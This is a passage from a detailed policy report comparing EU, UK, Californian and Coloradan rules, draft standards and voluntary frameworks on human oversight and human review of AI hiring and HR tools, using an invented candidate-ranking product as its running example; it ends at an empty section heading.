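Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt think this scheme has a gap (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Vendors must design for oversight and tell customers what to do, but the authors read the rules as leaving customers "not required to implement those measures in practice". They argue that the customer's general duty to follow the instructions doesn't clearly cover complex oversight mechanisms, and that the duty to monitor requires only passive observation, plus suspension if a risk arises. That leaves assigning competent people as the customer's only explicit oversight duty, which they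 find strange because customers are closest to what the system does in the real world.

Article 26 is stronger than they suggest. Paragraph 1 requires the customer to take measures to ensure that it follows the instructions, and Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to include the oversight measures. If the instructions require an employer to have someone read ten D applications for each vacancy, an employer that reads none isn't following them.

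Paragraph 3 also suggests that the customer must implement the provider's oversight measures. It preserves the customer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This freedom covers how to implement the measures, and it would make little sense if the customer could ignore them. Paragraph 1 refers to paragraph 3 directly.

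Others read the article this way too. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, lists implementing oversight measures among the customer's tasks and cites Article 26(3). *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats Article 26 as part of a system of obligations and rejects the idea that oversight is voluntary for customers.

Gardhouse and colleagues still have a point, because the Act never plainly states that customers must carry out these measures, and a company's lawyers could argue about what "appropriate" means. More importantly, the customer's duty is limited by what the vendor puts in the manual. If the manual's only instruction to recruiters is to "exercise good judgement", the employer has almost nothing specific to implement.

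A cautious vendor could also require too much oversight, such as having a recruiter read every résumé in full before looking at any grade. Few employers would comply, because they would save no time, and the vendor could then blame them for whatever went wrong. A buyer should read the oversight part of the manual before signing and ask whether its recruiters could do what the manual requires.

So the criticism seems to overstate what the law says, but it is a fair warning about how the law might work in practice. No court can settle the question soon, because the duties don't apply until December 2027.

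### Impact assessments and explanations

Article 27 requires some customers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would have to do this assessment before using the ranker, but an ordinary private employer would not.

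The assessment covers how and how often the customer will use the system, whom the system may harm and in what ways, how the customer will implement oversight, and what the customer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The customer must then send the results to the authority. Since the 2026 amendment, the customer can refer to or reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that it may already have to carry out under the GDPR.

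Article 86 applies to more customers, including private employers. A person can ask for an explanation if a customer's decision relied on the output of a high-risk system in any Annex III area except critical infrastructure, had legal or similarly significant effects on her, and in her view harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The customer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to reconsider it.

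The request for an explanation goes to the employer, not the vendor, but the ranker limits how well the employer can explain a grade. Punzi and colleagues therefore see the vendor's transparency duties as a way to make the right to an explanation work. An employer would struggle to answer the request if its recruiter saw a D and went on to the next candidate without writing anything down.

### The draft European standard

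Article 14 is short and general, and a European standard is supposed to supply the detail. Vendors don't have to follow the standard. But under Article 40, once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the table of contents from the German standards institute, gives a fair idea of its structure. The draft has three categories of oversight measure:

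- **Retrospective review**, which for the ranker might mean checking a sample of last week's grades.
- **Alert-triggered intervention**, where a person steps in after a warning, for example that an unusual share of applicants has received a D.
- **Continuous monitoring**, where someone watches the system as it works.

(The examples are illustrations and do not come from the draft.)

Before choosing measures, the vendor identifies ways the system could cause harm and considers a "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to step in before the harm occurs. This seems useful for the HR product. A review every few days can still help an applicant if rejections go out after a week, but it would be too late if the records agent changes someone's pay an hour before the payroll run. A clause also covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

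Another clause covers "overload and conflict", so the draft treats the reviewer's workload as part of the design, which Article 14 doesn't mention. The draft also covers testing for automation bias, whereas the Act refers only to awareness of it. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state, so a vendor that offers one "reject" button for everything may have to reconsider that design.

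The draft also sets limits on the remaining risk and conditions for measures that the vendor leaves to the customer. Depending on the details, these could stop vendors from using the manual to pass every difficult task to the customer. But according to StandICT.eu's summary page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it won't give an employer a full guide to its own duties.

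DIN opened the draft to public comment until 7 October 2026, and it was still a draft in early December. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to publish the main AI standards by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. The finished quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to reach the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

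Gardhouse and colleagues note that most members of the committee writing the standards come from industry, while academics and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the standards are not ready, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" under Article 41. Vendors could depart from those only if they justified a solution that was at least as good.

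### Spain's guide

Vendors that don't want to wait can use the guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). The guide is not binding. It dates from December 2025, before the amendment, and refers to an earlier plan for the standard, in which oversight shared Part 1 with logging and transparency.

AESIA is stricter than the Act about when people should intervene. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends a human in the loop for every action, however many there are. It advises against relying on a human on the loop, a term it uses only for someone who reviews actions afterwards, because harm to people's rights can be hard to undo. Baum and Laux use the term more broadly.

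For the ranker, AESIA's advice would mean that a recruiter confirms every grade, including every D, before it affects anyone. This would help applicants nobody would otherwise look at, but it would use up much of the time the ranker saves. The Act doesn't require this. The draft standard includes retrospective review as one of its categories, so it may be more flexible than AESIA's advice, at least where there is time to correct mistakes.

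AESIA's guide is more specific than the Act about who does what. The customer decides how much autonomy the system gets and writes down the procedure for it. The vendor builds the mechanisms for that level of autonomy and documents how to interrupt the system. At every level, AESIA wants a way to deactivate the system immediately, and it mentions a continuity plan so that work can continue. It also recommends testing people after training and running practice sessions with deliberate system errors.

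One of AESIA's two worked examples is fairly close to the ranker. A system proposes how much aid a family should get, and an official checks each proposal against the family's economic and social circumstances. The system must also be able to produce a plain-language explanation of why a family was turned down and what would have changed the result. Such an explanation would be more useful to a rejected applicant than a letter grade.

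### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. They can demand the vendor's documentation and the data it used to develop and test the system. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess the system and other methods have proved insufficient.

If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. For software, a recall can mean disabling it for customers. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents through the authority. If the documents are not enough to establish discrimination, these bodies can ask the authority to have the ranker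 tested.

Employers that breach Article 26 face the same Article 99 fines as vendors, so an employer that lets untrained staff oversee the ranker risks a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has an exclusive role where the same company, or the same corporate group, develops both the general-purpose model and the product. The July 2026 amendment expanded this role. For a ranker, it works out as follows:

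| Situation | Who supervises the vendor | Who supervises the employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor rents the model from a separate company | National authority | National authority |
| One company makes both the model and the ranker | AI Office | National authority |
| That company also uses the ranker for its own hiring | AI Office | AI Office |

The invented vendor rents its model, so it would deal with a national authority. The AI Office is also responsible for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. When one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office's role has exceptions, including for critical infrastructure, AI in regulated products, and some systems that banks or police forces provide.

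The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, and accept binding promises instead of continuing a case. It can impose the fines in Article 99 for a breach of any applicable provision, even one not on the article's ordinary list. To make a company cooperate, it can add penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €365 million a year, that is up to €50,000 a day. It must publish its decisions and name the companies.

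When one company makes both the model and the ranker, a bad hiring decision could involve two supervisors, one for the vendor's design of the ranker and one for the employer's use of it. A national authority that suspects the vendor can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If the ranker uses another company's model and the national authority can't get the information it needs about that model, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

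It is harder to tell which authority supervises a product that offers a choice of models. If a vendor lets each employer choose between the vendor's model and a competitor's, the same ranker seems to fall under the AI Office for some customers and a national authority for others. Article 75 does not address this case.

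## When does the law require a person to review an automated decision?

The AI Act's oversight duties won't apply to the candidate ranker until December 2027, but the GDPR has restricted automated decisions in the EU since May 2018. The UK, California and Colorado also have rules on them. None of these laws requires a person to check everything an AI feature produces. The important questions are whether a person took a real part in the decision before it took effect, and whether someone who loses out can ask a person to review it.

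### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Meeting notes rarely affect anyone that much, but cancelling someone's contract has a legal effect, and turning someone down for a job is similarly significant. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, gives the example of "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

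The Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, so an employer can break the rule even if no applicant complains. An organisation may still automate such a decision fully in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

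Consent is a weak basis for using the ranker because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. The contract exception is more promising for some employers. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with sixty applications would find it hard to show that need.

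The alternative is to have a person make the decision. According to Baum and Laux, many people read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. Under the authorities' guidelines, that person also needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a recruiter merely confirms every D with a click, the rejections are still solely automated under the guidelines.

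A genuine review can therefore take a rejection outside Article 22, even though it doesn't change the ranker's risk class under the AI Act.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The Court of Justice considered a similar division of labour in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A loan applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

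The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

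The candidate ranker also turns personal data into a prediction that someone else acts on. If recruiters reject nearly everyone with a D, the grade is arguably the decision, even though a recruiter formally makes it later. That argument is much weaker if they regularly interview people with a D and pass over people with an A. An employer can measure how closely recruiters follow the grades by counting how many applicants with each grade got an interview. The Court set no percentage at which a grade becomes the decision, and Baum and Laux treat the legal status of any particular score or ranking as a separate question of interpretation.

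The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA was responsible for its own use of people's data, while a SaaS vendor usually processes applicants' data on the employer's instructions. That makes the employer the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 22 would then bind the employer for the grade as well as the rejection. A vendor that built its own profiles of applicants and sold the same grade to several employers would be much closer to SCHUFA's position.

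### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus. The proposal was in a separate bill from the one that amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the proposed wording, a fully automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead, which would have helped the employer with sixty applications. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

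Member state governments seem to have been unconvinced by the proposed change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change. The Council was discussing a second compromise in April. The European Parliament must also agree before any change becomes law, and the existing Article 22 applies until then.

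### The UK: automation with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since changed its version roughly as the Commission wanted to change the EU's, and gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive.

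A UK employer can now generally let software reject applicants without relying on an exception, although restrictions remain for sensitive data. The employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

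These safeguards apply when a significant decision is made with "no meaningful human involvement". The UK's separate rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now contain the same test. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. A recruiter who relies mainly on a software-generated grade therefore has to do more to show meaningful involvement than one who uses software to check a work permit.

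The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026, updated 31 March), sets out the regulator's interpretation. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains the main point for employers, which is that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. If the ranker sends rejections overnight and a recruiter reads any complaints the next morning, the original decisions were still automated because she had no part in them, although her review may be the human intervention that the safeguards require.

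Many employers may be making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters make the decisions probably won't have set up the four safeguards.

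The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expected the final guidance in the summer of 2026. An employer that built its process around the March draft should compare it with the final text.

### California: three things the reviewer must do

California's rules are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The state approved them on 22 September 2025 and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. But businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) lists employment opportunities and pay among those decisions.

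The regulations cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out what human involvement requires. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
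- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter using the ranker would have to know what a D means, read the résumé as well as the grade, and be free to invite the applicant despite the D. If she meets these conditions, the ranker isn't automated decision-making technology under the regulations, and the employer avoids the duties that apply to such technology. The law firm Ogletree Deakins calls this the "human involvement" exception. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the exception brings California closer to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions.

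The exception can cover some applicants and not others. If the recruiter opens only applications graded A or B, a person is involved in the decisions to interview but not in most of the rejections.

An employer that uses the ranker without human involvement must notify applicants beforehand. The employer must explain in the notice how the system works, what role people play and what happens to applicants who opt out. Applicants also have a right to know how the ranker processed their data and what it produced. The employer must let them either opt out in favour of another process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

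Zweifel-Keegan points out an exception to this last duty that could cover many rankers. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology solely to assess someone's ability to do the job and the technology works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A rejected applicant in California could therefore receive a full notice and still have no right to a human review. The employer would need evidence that the ranker works, and the accuracy of a grade is difficult to measure, as discussed earlier.

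The regulations also exempt many small employers. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing that information.

### What is left of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI in May 2024, but it never took effect. Its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he wouldn't enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

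Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May. The new law drops the duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses on notices, records and the rights of people who receive unfavourable decisions. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

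Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about employment or pay. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law clearly covers the ranker, but not the meeting summariser if it only organises information for a person to read. It doesn't cover the records agent's routine scheduling unless that scheduling materially influences matters such as pay, but it would cover a decision to cut someone's pay.

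Colorado treats a recruiter's involvement differently from the UK and California. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Act has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. An employer might still argue that the ranker has no material influence if a recruiter studies every résumé and exercises independent judgement, but it would have to explain why it pays for a tool that doesn't materially influence its decisions.

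### The review an applicant can ask for in Colorado

If the ranker contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the ranker's role in it, and an explanation of her rights. She can ask for instructions on correcting her data and, to the extent commercially reasonable, for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". She can correct a missing qualification but has no right to correct the grade, because the Act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction.

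The Act defines meaningful human review in more detail than the UK and California tests do. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for the ranker would include the résumé. She also needs enough information to understand the ranker's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the grade.

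Finally, the recruiter must not "default to the system output". This is the hardest part to prove, because the result is the same whether she agrees with a D after careful thought or without thinking. Notes on what she read and why she agreed would help.

The vendor must give the employer instructions for use, monitoring and, where applicable, human review. It must also tell the employer about updates likely to affect the ranker's results. The vendor and the employer must each keep, for at least three years, the records they need to show compliance.

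Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require, "whenever feasible", a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and doesn't report to the person who did. It would also bar upper management from steering the reviewer and require the employer to protect the reviewer from retaliation. No automated decision-making technology could assist in the review, so a vendor probably couldn't add a second AI opinion to the appeal screen.

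The draft also lists factors for judging whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of a review and the employer's size. The employer has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. When someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. Its examples involve housing, and it isn't obvious whether losing one job opportunity would count.

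Some reviews under the draft could be quite limited. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum, and doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence. It would be risky for an employer to review a D in the same way, by checking only that the ranker ran without errors. A minimum credit score is a fixed rule, whereas a D is a judgement about a person's suitability, and the Act requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence.

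The rules may also have changed since August. The Colorado Attorney General planned to revise the draft and take comments until at least 26 October, according to the *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, and the department issued an interim version on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding.

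Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it if the employer ignores her request for a review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### Mobley v. Workday: can the vendor be liable?

She can still sue under discrimination law, as Derek Mobley did in the most closely watched American case on hiring software. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the software vendor Workday in federal court in California. He says he applied to more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

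His main claim is that Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on applicants based on race, age and disability, meaning that it disproportionately harmed protected groups even if nobody intended it to. How much the employers left to the software has become important to the case, although the case isn't about a right to human review.

Workday argued that it wasn't liable under the employment laws because it wasn't the applicants' "employer". In July 2024 the court dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. The court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. An employer's agent can itself legally count as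 an employer, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* notes.

On 16 May 2025 the court conditionally certified a nationwide group for the age claim, which allows other applicants aged 40 and above to receive notice of the case and join it. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) puts the potential group in the millions. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that some employers can turn the AI features on or off, which could make it difficult to find the right people. Records of each employer's settings could therefore matter as evidence years later.

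Workday also argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the California district court hearing the case reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. On 6 March, the court ruled on a motion to dismiss parts of the complaint. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little.

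*The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2 July 2026) reports that Workday then asked the court to dismiss parts of a third amended complaint, and Judge Rita Lin largely refused. The law firm Duane Morris describes the ruling as mostly procedural. It concerned the claims' connection to California and whether the plaintiffs had added more to the complaint than the court allowed.

These rulings let the case continue, but they don't establish that Workday's tools discriminated or that Workday was the employers' agent. At the early stages, the court decides only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

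If the agency theory survives, a vendor will have its own reasons to care how customers use its product. When recruiters read every application and often depart from the software's grades, the vendor can argue that they delegated little to it. That argument is much harder to make when the software rejects people overnight. But human review wouldn't automatically defeat a discrimination claim, because recruiters who start from a skewed list may still make skewed choices.

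Colorado's new law deals with vendor liability more directly. A vendor can be liable under the state's discrimination laws if an employer used the ranker as the vendor intended and the ranker materially influenced the unlawful decision. Each company is responsible for its share of the fault. The Act generally voids contract clauses that would make the employer pay for the vendor's own part in the discrimination.

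### The rules compared

The table treats the employer as the controller under data protection law, as it would normally be for the HR product.

| Law | Trigger | Who must comply | What the person must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 (since May 2018) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The employer; possibly a vendor that scores people on its own account | To keep a decision outside the rule: weigh all relevant data and change the outcome. Under the contract and consent exceptions: intervene on request and consider the person's objections |
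| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D (since 5 February 2026) | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The employer | To keep a decision outside the rule: influence it before it takes effect, with authority to change it. Otherwise: intervene on request |
| California's CCPA regulations (from 1 January 2027) | A significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Businesses above the CCPA's thresholds | To keep a decision outside the rule: interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and change the decision. On appeal, where the business offers one: overturn the decision |
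| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | An adverse outcome that technology materially influenced | Employers doing business in Colorado, whatever their size; vendors must supply information and instructions | On request, where commercially reasonable: examine primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and approve, modify or override the decision |
| US federal discrimination law (in force) | Among other things, a hiring practice with an unlawful disparate impact | Employers; possibly vendors as their agents, the theory in Mobley | No specific review duty |

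## What do voluntary standards and business customers ask for?

Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, none of the laws discussed so far clearly requires the HR vendor to give employers an off switch (a setting that disables an AI feature for a tenant, a group or a user). But an employer can refuse to buy the product without one. Customers often base such demands on voluntary standards, which they turn into questionnaires and contract terms.

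### ISO/IEC 42001: managing AI across a company

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, is a standard published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to manage its AI. It applies to organisations that provide or use AI products, so the HR vendor and its customers could both adopt it.

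ISO sells the text instead of publishing it freely. Annex A lists 38 controls, and these are the closest to human oversight:

- **Roles (A.3.2):** the organisation defines and assigns responsibilities for AI.
- **Monitoring (A.6.2.6):** it documents what the system needs once it is running, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
- **Event logs (A.6.2.8):** it decides when the system must keep logs, which has to include the time when the system is in use.
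- **Use (A.9.2 to A.9.4):** it sets processes and objectives for responsible use and makes sure that people use the system as intended.
- **Other companies (A.10.2):** it divides responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers.

A vendor could satisfy all of these without building an off switch. The guidance in Annex B goes further and suggests having reviewers check the output, with the authority to override it. But an organisation can leave out a control if it records a justification.

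An employer therefore learns little about the candidate ranker from the vendor's certificate alone. The employer should ask which products the certificate covers and ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the vendor included and the ones it left out.

ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but certification to it doesn't give a vendor the AI Act's presumption of conformity. The quality-management standard written for the Act is EN 18286.

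### ISO/IEC 42105: guidance on oversight itself

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, is more directly relevant but still a draft. It defines human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". In June 2026, ISO listed it as a final draft at stage 50.00, ready for the last formal vote. ISO appears not to have published it by early December.

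It builds on a specification on controllability, ISO/IEC TS 8200. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, that specification covers "transfer of control" from an AI system to a person or another outside agent. The Hub says designers should identify the exact points where this has to be possible. For the records agent, one such point is just before it saves a new salary. The agent also has to stop working on the record once the HR officer takes over, or the two could overwrite each other's changes.

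The draft's definition groups control and monitoring together. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) treats oversight and control as different mechanisms and describes some of their limits, including situations in which no existing method is good enough. The distinction matters to a buyer because an employer that receives a weekly report on the agent's edits can monitor the agent but may be unable to stop it.

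Since 42105 contains guidance rather than requirements, a vendor could follow it but couldn't be certified against it. ISO is also working on a standard for AI system logging, which had reached the same stage as 42105 in June. Its guidance for implementing 42001 was at a much earlier stage.

### NIST: deciding in advance when to switch something off

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST is free to read and entirely voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is revising the framework, so the numbering and wording may change. Several outcomes concern oversight, and the vendor or an employer could apply them to the ranker like this:

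| Outcome | What should be in place | For the ranker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GOVERN 3.2 | Policies that define people's roles in working with and overseeing AI | A named person who can switch off the ranker, and a deputy |
| GOVERN 6.2 | Contingency plans for failures of high-risk AI or data from other companies | A way to fill vacancies if the supplier withdraws the model |
| MAP 2.2 | Documentation of the system's knowledge limits and of how people will use and oversee its output | A warning that the ranker does badly on résumés with unusual layouts |
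| MAP 3.5 | Oversight processes that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented | A check of whether recruiters really open applications graded D |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring of the system's behaviour in production | A chart of the grades for each vacancy |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Monitoring plans that include appeal, override and decommissioning | A way for applicants to challenge a grade |

A company that has written an oversight procedure has defined and documented it, but must also assess it to achieve the MAP 3.5 outcome.

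Under MANAGE 2.4, the organisation should have working mechanisms, and people who understand their responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, explains superseding a system as bypassing it. An employer might bypass the ranker by having recruiters work from an unsorted list, disengage it by stopping grades from triggering automatic rejections, or deactivate it. NIST applies MANAGE 2.4 to single components as well as whole systems, so the vendor could replace a faulty résumé reader and keep the rest.

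The playbook gives five situations in which one of these steps may be necessary:

- the system has reached the end of its life;
- its risks exceed the level the organisation has decided to tolerate;
- the organisation doesn't have the capacity to fix the problem adequately;
- the available fixes wouldn't meet legal or other standards;
- monitoring shows an approaching risk that nobody can deal with in time.

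To use the second one, an organisation has to choose its limit before anything goes wrong. For example, the employer might decide in January to bypass the ranker if recruiters overturn more than a fifth of the D grades they check. If the figure reaches a quarter in May, the HR officer can act without first arguing about whether the problem is serious. NIST also suggests planning a backup, preserving material for investigators and lawyers, looking for the root cause, and setting criteria for switching the system back on. Employers could easily forget to set those criteria, and might then switch a feature back on to fill an urgent vacancy before anyone has fixed it.

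The framework's flexibility is a problem for buyers. NIST describes the playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" and invites organisations to use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. A vendor that advertises its product as "aligned with NIST" may therefore have done a lot or very little. The Secure Controls Framework's *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* (2026), from a public catalogue of controls, makes MANAGE 2.4 easier to test. It requires the organisation to define the criteria for deactivation and the responsible party, so a buyer can ask to see both.

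### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit, has written a much more detailed catalogue for AI. It contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026).

One of them, GRC-15, is called "Human supervision". It covers processes and technical measures to ensure "human oversight and control of the AI system" in line with regulation and the organisation's own risk management. That is hardly more specific than the AI Act, but the CSA also publishes instructions for auditors. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the auditor of a company like the HR vendor checks whether:

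- the company has documented the measures, including who is responsible for them;
- they comply with regulation and industry practice;
- they reflect the level of risk;
- the responsible people really carry them out, from design to decommissioning;
- the company measures how well they work;
- it reviews and updates them periodically.

The fifth check could be the most useful for the ranker, because the vendor would need a way to measure whether oversight works. The CSA doesn't prescribe a metric. A vendor could easily count how many recruiters have opened the explanation panel, but that wouldn't show whether anyone caught a bad grade.

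Control AIS-11 requires security boundaries for agents. Auditors check that the vendor has listed the actions each agent may take and enforces those limits technically. In sensitive domains, they also check whether users can override the agent or confirm its actions step by step. HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, has a requirement statement that fits the records agent even better. It requires that people be able to evaluate the model's output before relying on it and to intervene in actions the model starts, such as "modifying records".

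Customers also have duties under the matrix. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, auditors consider whether independent assessments cover the customer's own configuration of AI services. An employer with an excellent vendor could still do badly in this audit if nobody knows who turned the ranker on.

Bregkou compares the matrix with other frameworks. The EU AI Act fully matches 50 of the 247 controls, partly matches 112 and has no equivalent for 85, largely because it doesn't deal with matters such as data centre security. ISO/IEC 42001 fully matches 145. These figures measure how much of the matrix the other documents cover, not how much of the AI Act the matrix covers, so a vendor that meets all 247 controls can't conclude that it complies with the Act.

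### How buyers turn standards into questions

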